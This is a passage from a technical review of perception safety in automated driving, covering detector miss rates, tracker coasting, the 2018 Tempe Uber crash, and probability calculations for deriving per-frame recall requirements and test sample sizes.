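The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate up to about 75% and then levelled off. The length of the longest gap had a much larger effect. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough.

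These results support run limits for following a car, but the exact figures may not carry over to other systems. The experiments used artificial errors rather than a real detector's, and the planner was an early version with weaknesses. In another test, with a pedestrian standing in the road, Apollo failed even when it received the correct positions. Above 75%, more frequent detections stopped helping this planner, but another planner may need more or fewer.

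### The Tempe crash

A detector's errors can be dangerous even when the system keeps detecting an object. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an automated Volvo that Uber was testing struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 s before impact. The table follows the timeline in the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

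| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
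| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and the usual goal of objects in its class. For example, it would normally predict that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. It then had no record of the woman's steady movement across the road, and had to predict her path from her latest position and the new label. It treated objects labelled "other" as stationary.

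The system first lost the woman's history at 5.2 s, when lidar took over from radar. Radar had already estimated her speed, but the system treated her as a new object, so her identity changed as well as her label.

The system never labelled her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. According to the NTSB, if the system had continually classified her as a pedestrian, it might still have predicted a crossing path from her measured velocity. A correct and stable label would therefore have given the car a chance to react in time.

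The car was travelling at about 20 m/s. Uber had limited both its automatic braking, to 7 m/s², and how quickly the braking force could build up. Within these limits the car needed about 42 m to stop, so it had to start braking about 2.1 s before impact. The system detected the emergency only 1.2 s before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. By then even the maximum permitted braking could not prevent the collision, so the system sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

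The changing labels explain why the automated system reacted so late, but the NTSB named as the probable cause of the crash the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators as contributing factors.

The system tracked the woman until the crash. If any label counts as a detection, the car's performance looks acceptable, because the record contains no long run of misses and the first detection came 3.5 s before the car had to brake. If only the label "pedestrian" counts, the whole record is one 5.6 s run of misses. Neither count shows that the system repeatedly lost her motion history.

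A stability requirement would have caught the problem in the Tempe record. Hekmatnejad and colleagues require a new object to receive a lasting class within one second, and the record had violated that rule by about 3.8 s before impact, whether or not "other" counts as a class.

Piazzoni and colleagues tried to reproduce this failure in a second set of experiments, with a pedestrian crossing the road in front of the car. Apollo received a correct detection in every frame, but the simulator cut the link to earlier frames with a set probability, which could make the pedestrian appear to be a new object. As this probability approached 0.5, or an average of two frames between breaks, Apollo could no longer estimate the pedestrian's velocity and did not brake.

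When Apollo was following a car, it handled frequent short interruptions better than rare long ones. The car ahead is already in the vehicle's path, so its current position is enough to justify braking. A pedestrian approaching from the side doesn't enter the path until late, so the planner needs the pedestrian's velocity to predict the collision. Noise in the pedestrian's measured position, by contrast, had little effect on safety.

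A stable label alone would not have been enough in Tempe. The software kept the label "bicycle" for 1.1 s, and for most of that time it predicted that the woman would travel along the next lane. If it had labelled her "other" throughout, it would have met a requirement for stable labels but treated her as stationary in every frame. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that an object keeps its tracking history when its label changes.

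## What a tracker does with a missed frame

In the stopped-car case, the detector missed the stopped vehicle for a run of frames. The tracker predicted where the vehicle was, which kept the car braking for the first 0.9 s of the run. Such predictions become less accurate with each missed frame.

### One tracking cycle

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, describe the most common design, which goes through the same five steps for every frame:

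1. The tracker predicts where each tracked object should be now, from its last estimated position and velocity.
2. It matches the new detections to the predictions. Many trackers measure the fit by how far the detected and predicted boxes overlap, and use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for pairing two lists, to find the pairs with the best total fit.
3. It updates each matched track by moving the estimate part of the way towards the detection.
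4. It creates a new track once the detector has found an unmatched object in enough consecutive frames.
5. It deletes a track that has gone without a matching detection for a set number of frames.

This design is still in use. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes a 2025 roadside lidar tracker that combines the same kind of prediction with Hungarian matching.

When the detector misses an object in a frame, the tracker has no detection to match to it, so it skips the update and moves one frame closer to deleting the track. The tracker in *Collaborative Trajectory Prediction via Late Fusion* (2026) counts consecutive prediction-only steps for each object.

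A miss can also cause a wrong match. *Efficient Online 3D Multi-Camera Multi-Object Tracking and Pose Estimation* (2026) notes that if the tracker accepts poor matches, it may assign a false detection to the track of an object that the detector missed. The track then follows the false detection. A stricter matching rule reduces this risk but makes the tracker more likely to reject the real object when it reappears some distance from its predicted position.

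### Prediction without correction

Trackers of this kind usually rely on a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a prediction with a noisy measurement. For each object, the filter stores an estimate $\hat{x}$ of position and velocity, and a matrix $P$ that expresses how uncertain they are. In the simplest model, the object keeps a constant velocity between frames. Along one direction, with $\Delta t$ seconds between frames, the prediction step is

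$$\hat{x}_{t+1|t}=A\hat{x}_{t|t},\qquad P_{t+1|t}=AP_{t|t}A^{\mathsf T}+Q,\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}1&\Delta t\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The subscript $t+1|t$ marks an estimate for frame $t+1$ that uses detections up to frame $t$. $Q$, the process noise, is an allowance for changes in velocity that the model leaves out. The update step is

$$\hat{x}_{t+1|t+1}=\hat{x}_{t+1|t}+\gamma K\,(y-C\hat{x}_{t+1|t}),\qquad P_{t+1|t+1}=P_{t+1|t}-\gamma KCP_{t+1|t}$$

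$$K=P_{t+1|t}C^{\mathsf T}\big(CP_{t+1|t}C^{\mathsf T}+R\big)^{-1}$$

where $y$ is the detected position, $C=(1\;\;0)$ picks the position out of the estimate, and $R$ is the variance of the detector's position error. The gain $K$ determines how much weight the detection receives. The switch $\gamma$ is 1 if the detector found the object and 0 if it missed it.

In a missed frame, both correction terms are zero and the prediction becomes the new estimate. Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues derived this in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2004) by treating a missing measurement as one whose variance grows without limit. As the variance grows, the measurement carries less information and its weight falls to zero.

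### Coasting for 0.9 seconds

Suppose the detector loses a pedestrian whose position the filter knows to within 0.2 m and whose speed it knows to within 0.5 m/s (both are standard deviations). If the two errors are uncorrelated and there is no process noise, the position uncertainty after $t$ seconds is

$$\sigma(t)=\sqrt{0.2^2+(0.5\,t)^2}$$

The table compares this with the distance between the pedestrian's predicted and actual positions if the pedestrian starts to accelerate at 1 m/s² when the misses begin.

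| Time without a detection | Uncertainty according to the filter | Error caused by the acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 0.25 m | 0.05 m |
| 0.9 s | 0.49 m | 0.41 m |
| 2.0 s | 1.02 m | 2.00 m |

The filter's stated uncertainty grows roughly in proportion to time, but the error from acceleration grows with the square of time and exceeds it after about 1.1 s. The stated uncertainty leaves out this error because it is calculated for a constant velocity. Process noise is meant to correct for this. Allowing for an unknown steady acceleration of about 1 m/s² raises the stated uncertainty at 0.9 s from 0.49 m to 0.64 m.

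An error of 0.4 m may be enough to prevent a match when the pedestrian reappears. A box 0.5 m wide shifted sideways by 0.4 m shares 0.1 m with its old position, out of the 0.9 m that the two cover together, so their overlap is 0.11. A tracker that requires an overlap of 0.3 would treat the pedestrian as a new object and discard the old velocity, much as Uber's software did in Tempe. A tracker that instead compares the distance with its own uncertainty would accept the match, because 0.41 m is less than one standard deviation.

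Even after a successful match, the filter's velocity estimate takes longer to recover than its position estimate. If the detector's position error has a standard deviation of 0.2 m, the filter moves its position estimate 86% of the way to the new detection, compared with about half when it has missed no frames. An accurate detection thus leaves the position estimate only 0.06 m off. But the pedestrian's speed has changed by 0.9 m/s, and the filter corrects its speed estimate by only 0.32 m/s.

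### How often detections must arrive

Control theorists have studied the same equations for sensors that send measurements over unreliable radio links. Sinopoli and colleagues assumed that each measurement arrives with the same probability, independently of the others. They proved that some systems have a critical arrival rate above which the average squared estimation error stays bounded. At or below that rate, the error can grow without limit.

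The critical rate depends on how quickly errors grow without measurements. If $\alpha$ is the largest factor by which the model multiplies an error from one frame to the next (the largest absolute eigenvalue of $A$), the critical rate is at least $1-1/\alpha^2$. In one example, errors grow by a factor of 1.25 per step and the critical rate is exactly 0.36. *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2010) showed that the critical rate equals this lower bound for a much wider class of systems.

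For a target moving at constant velocity, $\alpha$ is 1 and the formula gives a critical rate of zero. Neither result strictly proves this, because the 2004 theorem on the critical rate requires errors that grow exponentially, and the 2010 proof requires a diagonalisable matrix, which the constant-velocity matrix is not. But a direct argument gives the same answer. Even a crude estimate from the last two detections has an error variance that grows only as a power of their age, while the probability of a long gap falls exponentially with its length. The average error variance therefore stays finite at any detection rate above zero.

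This is a very weak guarantee. A detector that finds a pedestrian in one frame out of a hundred meets it. At 10 frames a second, the average wait for a detection is then 10 s, after which the position uncertainty in the example above is 5 m. *Kalman Filtering Over a Packet-Dropping Network* (Shi, Epstein and Murray, 2010) uses a measure closer to a safety requirement, the probability that the uncertainty stays within a given bound. For the pedestrian, a bound of 0.5 m allows 0.9 s without a detection, or nine missed frames at 10 frames a second. A limit on the tracker's uncertainty therefore limits how many frames in a row the detector can miss.

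Sinopoli and colleagues acknowledge that losses in a real network will generally be correlated. You, Fu and Xie (2011), in *Mean square stability for Kalman filtering with Markovian packet losses*, extended the theory to losses that come in bursts. They used the same two-state process as Piazzoni and colleagues' simulations, in which a missed object becomes detected again with probability $b$ in each frame. For the average error to stay bounded, it is necessary that

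$$\alpha^2(1-b)<1$$

and for several classes of system this is also sufficient. The probability that a run of misses begins does not appear in the condition. In the example with a growth factor of 1.25, $b$ must be above 0.36, so the average gap must be shorter than 2.8 frames. A sensor that delivers 90% of its measurements but has gaps averaging four frames fails this condition, while one that delivers 40% independently passes. With constant velocity, any $b$ above zero is enough, for the same reason as before.

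Both analyses also assume that whether a measurement arrives does not depend on the target's state. Sinopoli and colleagues note that this assumption fails for targets near the edge of a sensor network. It also fails for cameras when a pedestrian disappears by stepping behind a van. The miss is then evidence of where the pedestrian is, but the filter does not use it.

### The cost of accepting and dropping tracks

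A confirmation rule keeps isolated false detections from reaching the planner. The table compares three rules over the first five frames, assuming detections are independent across frames. The last column is for a false detection that appears in the same place in 5% of frames.

| Rule | Earliest confirmation | Real object, detected in 90% of frames | Real object, detected in 50% of frames | False detection |
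|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detection | Frame 1 | >0.999 | 0.969 | 0.226 |
| 3 of 5 frames | Frame 3 | 0.991 | 0.500 | 0.0012 |
| 3 frames in a row | Frame 3 | 0.875 | 0.250 | 0.0004 |

The 3-of-5 rule makes a false track almost 200 times less likely than accepting a single detection, and it rejects fewer than one in a hundred real objects that the detector finds in 90% of frames. But it needs at least three frames, so at 10 frames a second the tracker accepts an object no earlier than 0.2 s after the first detection. A car at 60 km/h travels 3.3 m in that time. The rule is much less effective for objects that are hard to detect. If the detector finds them in only 50% of frames, half are still unconfirmed after five frames.

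Confirmation also fails to stop false detections that persist. Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware faults that matter*, simulated memory faults that leave one bit of a detector permanently stuck at 1. They counted part of the image as falsely occupied if false detections covered it in at least 10 of the 15 frames in half a second of 30 Hz video. About 1.8% of faults in the network's intermediate values and 3% of faults in its stored weights created false objects that passed this test. These percentages are only a rough guide because they come from a single sequence of 126 images. The false objects were often huge, and those from faulty weights covered more than 83% of the image on average.

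The deletion rule involves a similar choice. Jia and colleagues cite a recommendation to keep an undetected object for a number of frames equal to twice the frame rate, which is 60 frames at 30 Hz. This bridges gaps of up to 2 s, but it also keeps a false object for 2 s after its last false detection. A car at 60 km/h covers 33 m in that time. They note that deployed systems usually delete tracks sooner.

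A system can keep a stationary object for much longer, since its position does not change. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four commercial car models with altered stop and speed-limit signs. Once a car had detected a sign, it commonly kept the sign in memory until it had passed it, whereas ordinary tracking typically keeps an undetected object for less than 3 s. A system that remembers signs in this way ignores a sign only if it misses it at every opportunity, but one false detection is enough to create a sign that does not exist. If the camera has 30 independent opportunities, a detector that misses the sign 90% of the time will miss it completely in only 4% of approaches. A false sign that appears 5% of the time will enter the memory in 79% of approaches.

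### Before the first detection

Neither a long memory nor a good motion model helps with an object that has no track. A new track also helps less than an old one because its velocity is still uncertain. If each detection has a position error of 0.2 m, two detections 0.1 s apart give a velocity error of 2.8 m/s, which is faster than most people walk. The filter needs about six detections at that rate to reduce the error to the 0.5 m/s in the coasting example. If the detector loses the pedestrian after two detections, the position uncertainty 0.9 s later is 2.7 m instead of 0.49 m. A run of misses early in an encounter therefore degrades the position estimate more than an equally long run later, even if the tracker keeps the object through both.

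In tests for automated racing, *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) found the largest position errors when a track began. In one scenario, a car pulled out to overtake, revealing a stopped vehicle hidden by the car in front. The initial error was 0.29 m longitudinally and 0.83 m laterally. The pipeline created the track immediately, which left enough time to change the overtaking path.

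Relying on existing tracks can even delay a first detection. *CARE* (2026) simulated a system that had to choose where to aim a lidar limited to a tenth of its normal measurements. In one scenario, a pedestrian darted out from behind a parked vehicle. When the system aimed the lidar using only its tracking history, it detected the pedestrian at 11.9 m and braked in three of five runs. When it also used a camera to look for new objects, it detected the pedestrian at about 15 m and braked in every run. No run ended in a collision. Adding the camera made no difference when a vehicle cut in, because the vehicle was large enough to detect with few measurements. The simulation used a simple rule for detection instead of a trained network.

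### How many frames must fail

Much of the evidence on lost tracks comes from security research, where researchers try to make a system overlook an object. Early work measured success by the share of frames in which the detector missed the object. Jia and colleagues argued that this overstates the danger, because the tracker maintains the track through most gaps in detection. They tested a common detector and tracker on 20 driving clips at 30 frames a second. With the 60-frame deletion rule, reliably erasing a track took 60 consecutive misses.

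They convert this into a required miss rate of more than 98%, or 59 frames out of 60. The conversion is misleading because a miss rate that high neither guarantees 60 consecutive misses nor is needed to produce them. If misses were independent and occurred at a rate of 59 in 60, a given stretch of 60 frames would consist entirely of misses only 36% of the time. A detector that misses an object for 60 frames in a row during a 300-frame encounter, and detects it in the other 240, has a miss rate of 20%.

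Shorter gaps also broke the track in up to about 25% of cases, when the car changed direction during the gap and the object did not reappear where the tracker expected it. Misplaced detections were far more damaging than misses. A few frames of them, usually two or three, could give the track a false velocity and separate it from the real object, and a limit on misses alone does not cover that failure.

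Scattered misses do little harm on recorded data. *Efficient Online 3D Multi-Camera Multi-Object Tracking and Pose Estimation* reports a test that randomly deleted detections of people filmed by several cameras. In one sequence, the average error in the position of body joints was 37.8 mm with all detections, 39.2 mm with 20% deleted from each camera, and 41.1 mm with 50% deleted. The extra cameras explain some of this resilience. With four cameras, for example, if half of each camera's detections were deleted independently, all four would miss a person in only one frame in sixteen. Random deletion is also a mild test because, according to *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, short misses tend to cluster where two road users are negotiating who goes first.

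*Towards Accurate State Estimation* (2025) instead removed 10 or 20 consecutive detections of objects that had already appeared in at least 35 frames of KITTI, a public set of driving recordings. With 10-frame gaps, a filter with a more detailed motion model scored only 0.4 points higher than the ordinary Kalman filter. A score for the whole dataset can hide a few large errors, so the small difference doesn't show that the ordinary filter predicted every object well. The objects also had long histories before the gap, which is the easiest case for coasting.

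Whether a lost detection affects the vehicle depends mainly on where it happens. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, filmed altered stop signs from 45 m to 4 m away and measured how often four detectors missed them. They then dropped detections at the same rates in a driving simulator. Average miss rates ranged from 5% to 71%, but the simulated car never ran a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

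The averages give equal weight to every distance, including those at which the detectors perform poorly anyway. The detector with the 71% miss rate also missed an unaltered sign 66% of the time, because it could not find any sign beyond 20 m. At closer range, detection was usually good enough for the tracker to be tracking the sign before the car had to brake. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 m to stop, and one of the other detectors found the altered sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 m.

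Wang and colleagues then redesigned the alterations to cause misses just before the braking point. For one detector, the average miss rate rose from 41% to 62%, but between 20 and 25 m it rose from 12% to 93%. At 35 mph, where the car needed about 20 m to stop, it ran the sign in all ten trials, compared with none before the redesign.

The outcome also depended on the brakes, and possibly on the deletion rule. The original alterations were tested at 35 mph with two tracker settings from open-source driving software. With braking limited to 3.4 m/s², the car ran the sign in 20% of runs when the tracker dropped objects after six misses, and in 50% when it dropped them after five. With braking of 6 m/s², it always stopped. Ten runs per setting are too few to separate the two trackers. The brakes mattered because at 3.4 m/s² the car needs 36 m to stop, and at that distance the detector missed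 the altered sign in almost every frame, so there was usually no track to preserve.

These simulations dropped each detection independently within a distance band. A real detector with the same average rates but clustered misses would produce longer gaps, so the early result that no car ran a sign may be too optimistic.

*PaniCar* (2025) studied misses that can occur in ordinary traffic, using a detector that loses vehicles when emergency lights are flashing. It added three widely used trackers, DeepSORT, OC-SORT and ByteTrack, but none made up for the lost detections. Part of the reason may be that the standard versions of these trackers keep predicting an undetected object's position internally but generally leave the object out of their output until it is detected again. Autoware's tracker, by contrast, publishes predicted positions on a timer. Two systems can therefore coast for the same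 number of frames while only one reports the object to the planner.

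## Working back to a miss rate for each frame

A requirement on an encounter gives the number of misses the vehicle can survive. The people who train the detector need a per-frame miss rate, which they can measure on labelled images. Converting one to the other is easy if misses are independent, meaning that a miss in one frame doesn't change the probability of a miss in the next. This assumption is doubtful because successive images of the same object look nearly alike, but almost every probability below depends on it.

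Suppose an encounter lasts *n* frames, the detector misses the object in each frame with probability *p*, and the encounter fails if there are at least *m* misses. Any particular arrangement of exactly *i* misses has probability $p^i(1-p)^{n-i}$, and there are $\binom{n}{i}$ such arrangements. The probability of failure is therefore the binomial sum

$$P(\text{failure})=\sum_{i=m}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p^{i}(1-p)^{n-i}$$

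An engineer sets this sum equal to the failure probability that the safety analysis allows and solves for *p*. The sum rises steadily with *p*, so although no simple formula gives the answer, the engineer can find it from a graph or by trial and error.

### Twelve images of a runway sign

Ganesh Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center works through such a calculation in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. The example is a warning system for taxiing aircraft. A network searches images from a forward-facing camera for the No Entry signs that mark restricted areas of an airport, and the system alerts the crew when it confirms one.

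The pilots also watch for signs, so a failure of the alert counts as minor, and aviation guidance allows 10⁻³ minor failures per flight hour. The safety analysis allots 4×10⁻⁴ per flight to signs that the system fails to confirm, then halves this because there are two signs per flight on average. Pai calls the result, 2×10⁻⁴, a limit per taxi operation, but after the halving it is more precisely a limit per sign.

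The system has twelve images in which to find each sign, a number that Pai takes from an earlier study. The number seems to follow from the other figures in the example. An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots (15.4 m/s) must detect the sign from at most 85 m away. It covers 46 m while the pilot reacts and another 20 m while braking at 6 m/s². That leaves 19 m, or 1.2 s, which is enough for twelve images at about ten a second.

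The system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of the twelve images, in any order. Seven misses therefore mean failure, and the condition on the miss rate is

$$\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}p^{i}(1-p)^{12-i}\le 2\times10^{-4}$$

The largest miss rate that satisfies this is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, and at that rate the sum is 5.0×10⁻⁵, a quarter of what the target allows. The network must therefore have a recall of at least 0.9 on the test images.

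A recall of 0.9 on each frame is enough for a system that may fail only once in 5,000 signs. Failure takes seven misses, so its probability grows roughly as the seventh power of the miss rate. Halving the miss rate from 0.1 to 0.05 makes failure about 100 times less likely. A target ten times as strict would lower the tolerable miss rate only from 0.124 to 0.087.

Multiplying these probabilities assumes that misses are independent from one image to the next. As in Hawkins's stop-sign example, a network could reach the same recall by missing the same one sign in ten in all twelve images. It would then fail on 10% of signs, or 500 times the target. Pai accepts that successive images are not independent and defends the assumption only for setting the requirement, not for verifying it.

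### Choosing the confirmation threshold

The tolerable miss rate depends heavily on how many detections the system needs before it confirms a sign. The target in the table is always 2×10⁻⁴. The last column gives the probability that the system confirms a false sign, which rises as the required number of detections falls. It assumes that the network reports the false sign in 5% of images, again independently.

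| Detections needed out of 12 | Misses that cause failure | Highest tolerable miss rate | Chance of confirming the false sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 0.083 | 5×10⁻⁷ |
| 6 | 7 | 0.124 | 1.1×10⁻⁵ |
| 5 | 8 | 0.173 | 1.8×10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 10 | 0.299 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 12 | 0.492 | 0.46 |

If only misses count, the lowest threshold is always best, because a system that accepted a single detection could use a network that misses the sign in almost half of the images. Pai leaves false alerts to future work. The example assumes that nothing at the airport resembles a No Entry sign, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer a threshold of six to one of five.

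The paper gives slightly higher tolerable rates of 0.087 for a threshold of seven and 0.177 for a threshold of five, apparently read from a graph. At those rates the failure probability is about 2.5×10⁻⁴, a little over the target. The paper's figure of 0.124 for a threshold of six is correct.

The system comes from Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*. According to Pai, they chose a threshold of five and a maximum miss rate of 0.19 using a Poisson distribution, while acknowledging that a binomial one would be more precise. With those values, the binomial sum gives a failure probability of 4.0×10⁻⁴, twice the target per sign. It also equals the allowance per flight before the halving, though that may be a coincidence.

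The choice of distribution doesn't explain the higher figure. A Poisson distribution describes a count by its average alone, so it gives some probability to more than twelve misses in twelve images and overstates the chance of very bad sequences. If it were applied directly to the number of misses, with a threshold of five and the same target, it would allow a miss rate of 0.128, compared with 0.173 for the binomial.

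### The extra limit of 0.187

Pai adds a further requirement, a "tolerable miss ratio", which is meant to limit the proportion of misses in each sequence of twelve images. It equals the expected number of misses plus one standard deviation, divided by twelve:

$$\frac{12\times0.1+\sqrt{12\times0.1\times0.9}}{12}\approx0.187$$

Two misses in twelve frames is a proportion of 0.167 and three is 0.25, so a sequence with three misses exceeds the limit. If misses are independent and occur at the permitted rate of 0.1, 11% of sequences will have three or more. A network with that miss rate would meet the recall requirement but exceed this limit on about one sign in nine. The system would still confirm almost all of those signs, because it tolerates six misses. Reducing the fraction of sequences that exceed the limit to 2×10⁻⁴ would require a miss rate of about 0.01, a tenth of the rate Pai specifies.

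The limit could instead apply to the average over many sequences, but it would then be redundant, because the miss rate already has to be 0.1 or less. It would also be unsafe by itself, since a network with an average miss rate of 0.187 would have a 2.6×10⁻³ probability of failing to confirm a sign, thirteen times the target.

A tester might still use 0.187 as a warning level and investigate if many more than 11% of sequences exceeded it. This would reveal a miss rate that is too high, but it could overlook clustered misses. The network that misses every tenth sign in all twelve images exceeds the warning level in 10% of sequences, about as often as a network with independent misses.

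### Fourteen misses in 55 frames

In the stopped-car case, Salay and colleagues go the other way, from a measured miss rate to a bound on the probability of a crash. A crash requires at least 14 misses, and a comfortable stop from top speed takes 55 frames. If misses are independent, the probability of a dangerous encounter is at most

$$\sum_{i=14}^{55}\binom{55}{i}p^{i}(1-p)^{55-i}$$

They estimated *p* by running PointPillars, a widely used lidar detector, on frames from the KITTI recordings in which a car was ahead. They tested crowded scenes separately because they expected more misses there, and defined a scene as crowded if it had more than ten objects within 40 m. To allow for sampling error, they used the upper end of a 99% confidence interval instead of the measured rate. The last column below shows the sum without that allowance.

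| Scenes | Frames tested | Measured miss rate | Upper bound on miss rate | Chance of 14 or more misses, at the upper bound | The same, at the measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 0.052 | 0.067 | 1.15×10⁻⁵ | 6.0×10⁻⁷ |
| Crowded | 67 | 0.045 | 0.110 | 2.06×10⁻³ | 1.1×10⁻⁷ |

The detector missed slightly fewer cars in the crowded scenes, yet the bound for those scenes is about 180 times higher, entirely because of the sample size. A rate of 0.045 in 67 frames is three misses, too few to estimate the true rate precisely, and the sum greatly magnifies the uncertainty.

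Even 0.110 is probably too low for an upper bound. Salay and colleagues calculated the confidence interval with a normal approximation, which is unreliable with only three misses. An exact binomial interval at the same confidence level reaches 0.154, which raises the chance of 14 or more misses from 0.2% to almost 4%.

Weighting the two results by how common each kind of scene is gives about 1.0×10⁻⁴ per encounter. Crowded scenes make up at most 4.3% of the total but contribute 89% of this figure. Labelling a few hundred more crowded frames would probably lower the bound more than retraining the detector would.

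Their final result is a crash probability of 2.2×10⁻⁷ per frame. They assume that the car comes up behind a stopped vehicle at every intersection and that intersections are 500 m apart on average. One crash in 10,000 such encounters then means one crash every 5,000 km. The real rate should be far lower if misses are independent, because 14 scattered misses rarely cause a crash.

### How strict a window requirement is

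The rule of Gauerhof and colleagues, that a detector should miss an object in no more than 1 in 5 frames, sounds like a demand for 80% recall. As a requirement on every five-frame window, it is much stricter. Even at a recall of 95%, the chance that a given window contains two or more misses is

$$1-0.95^5-5\times0.05\times0.95^4\approx0.023$$

The 90-frame approach to the crossing contains many windows. It meets the rule only if at least four detections separate any two misses, and $\binom{n-4(i-1)}{i}$ arrangements of *i* misses in *n* frames have this property. The probability of meeting the rule throughout is therefore

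$$\sum_{i}\binom{n-4(i-1)}{i}p^{i}(1-p)^{n-i}$$

For 90 frames and a recall of 95%, this comes to 0.496. A detector that most developers would call good would therefore break the rule at least once in about half of all approaches.

| Meaning given to "1 in 5" | Recall needed if misses are independent |
|---|---|
| An average over all frames | 80% |
| 99% of five-frame windows, as in the safety case for SMIRK | 96.7% |
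| Every window, in 99% of 90-frame approaches | 99.5% |

If the rule is read literally, with no exceptions, it has no equivalent miss rate, because independent misses at any rate above zero will eventually put two in the same window. To turn a window requirement into a recall figure, engineers first have to decide how often a breach is acceptable, and Gauerhof and colleagues don't specify this.

### The chance of a run

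For a run limit, the order of the misses matters, so the binomial sum no longer applies. The mathematician Abraham de Moivre solved the equivalent problem for games of chance in 1738, as Malinovsky (2020), in *A note on the closed-form solution for the longest head run problem*, recounts. Let $P_n$ be the probability that *n* frames contain at least one run of *k* or more misses. The first such run can reach length *k* exactly at frame *n* only if three things happen: the detector misses the last *k* frames, it finds the object in the frame before them, and no run of that length occurs earlier. This gives

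$$P_n=P_{n-1}+(1-P_{n-k-1})(1-p)\,p^k$$

with $P_k=p^k$ and a probability of zero for fewer than *k* frames. A spreadsheet can fill in the values one frame at a time. For a direct formula, Villarino (2008), in *The Probability of a Run*, gives a short proof that

$$P_n=1-\beta_n+p^k\beta_{n-k},\qquad \beta_n=\sum_{l=0}^{\lfloor n/(k+1)\rfloor}(-1)^l\binom{n-lk}{l}\big((1-p)p^k\big)^l$$

If *k* is at least half of *n*, two separate runs cannot fit into the encounter, and Malinovsky shows that the answer reduces to

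$$P_n=p^k+(n-k)(1-p)\,p^k$$

In longer encounters this simpler expression is an upper bound, and it is very close to the exact value when runs are rare. The next table gives the probabilities for the 90-frame approach to the crossing.

| Per-frame miss rate | Run of 3 or more | Run of 5 or more | Run of 9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.0% | 0.003% | 1.5×10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.1 | 7.6% | 0.08% | 7×10⁻⁸ |
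| 0.2 | 44% | 2.2% | 3×10⁻⁵ |

Under this premise, when runs are rare, each additional frame in a run multiplies its probability by roughly the miss rate, so long runs almost never occur. In the stopped-car case, the tracker drops the vehicle only after nine consecutive misses. At a miss rate of 0.067, the chance of such a run in 55 frames is 1.2×10⁻⁹. If the tracker already has the vehicle when braking begins, a crash requires such a run. The premise that Salay and colleagues used would therefore support a bound almost 10,000 times lower than their 1.15×10⁻⁵.

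The lower figure is not credible. It implies that a detector that misses the car ahead in one frame out of fifteen would lose track of it only once in about 840 million encounters. The evidence for this is some 1,500 labelled frames and the assumption that nine small probabilities can be multiplied together. Salay and colleagues get a less extreme number by allowing the misses to fall anywhere, but it depends on the same assumption.

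### How much testing the miss rate needs

The per-frame rate is attractive partly because it promises to make testing cheaper. Pai calculates how many test images are enough to keep the measured miss rate close to the true one, using Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that holds whatever the distribution of the images:

$$\eta\ge\frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

Here $\eta$ is the number of independent images, $\epsilon$ is the tolerated error and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of exceeding it. Pai sets $\epsilon$ to 0.012, half the gap between the required 0.1 and the tolerable 0.124, and $\delta$ to 0.001, which gives 26,393 images. Pai notes that this is pessimistic and that a normal approximation would allow a smaller sample. For a miss rate of 0.1, that works out at about 6,800 images.

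The alternative is to test the encounter requirement directly by counting signs that the system fails to confirm. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, give the minimum number of independent trials needed to show that a failure probability is no higher than $\alpha$, if none of the trials fails:

$$n\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

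For a target of 2×10⁻⁴ and Pai's $\delta$ of 0.001, this is about 34,500 signs, all of them confirmed. If each sign supplies twelve independent images, the 26,393 images come from 2,200 signs, and the per-frame route needs about a sixteenth as many signs. But if the twelve images of a sign are so similar that they count as one, it needs 26,393 signs, and most of the saving disappears. The measured miss rate would then also be of little use for estimating how often seven misses fall on the same sign.

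Patel and Jung count a whole recorded sequence as one trial unless someone has shown that its frames are independent. They studied the same type of network as Salay and colleagues, also on KITTI. Their own target concerns false detections, but they point out that the formula applies equally to missed objects. The part of KITTI they used for evaluation has 3,769 frames but only 45 separate drives. If the detector completed all 45 without a failure, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails on fewer than 6.4% of drives.

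## Why misses in successive frames are not independent

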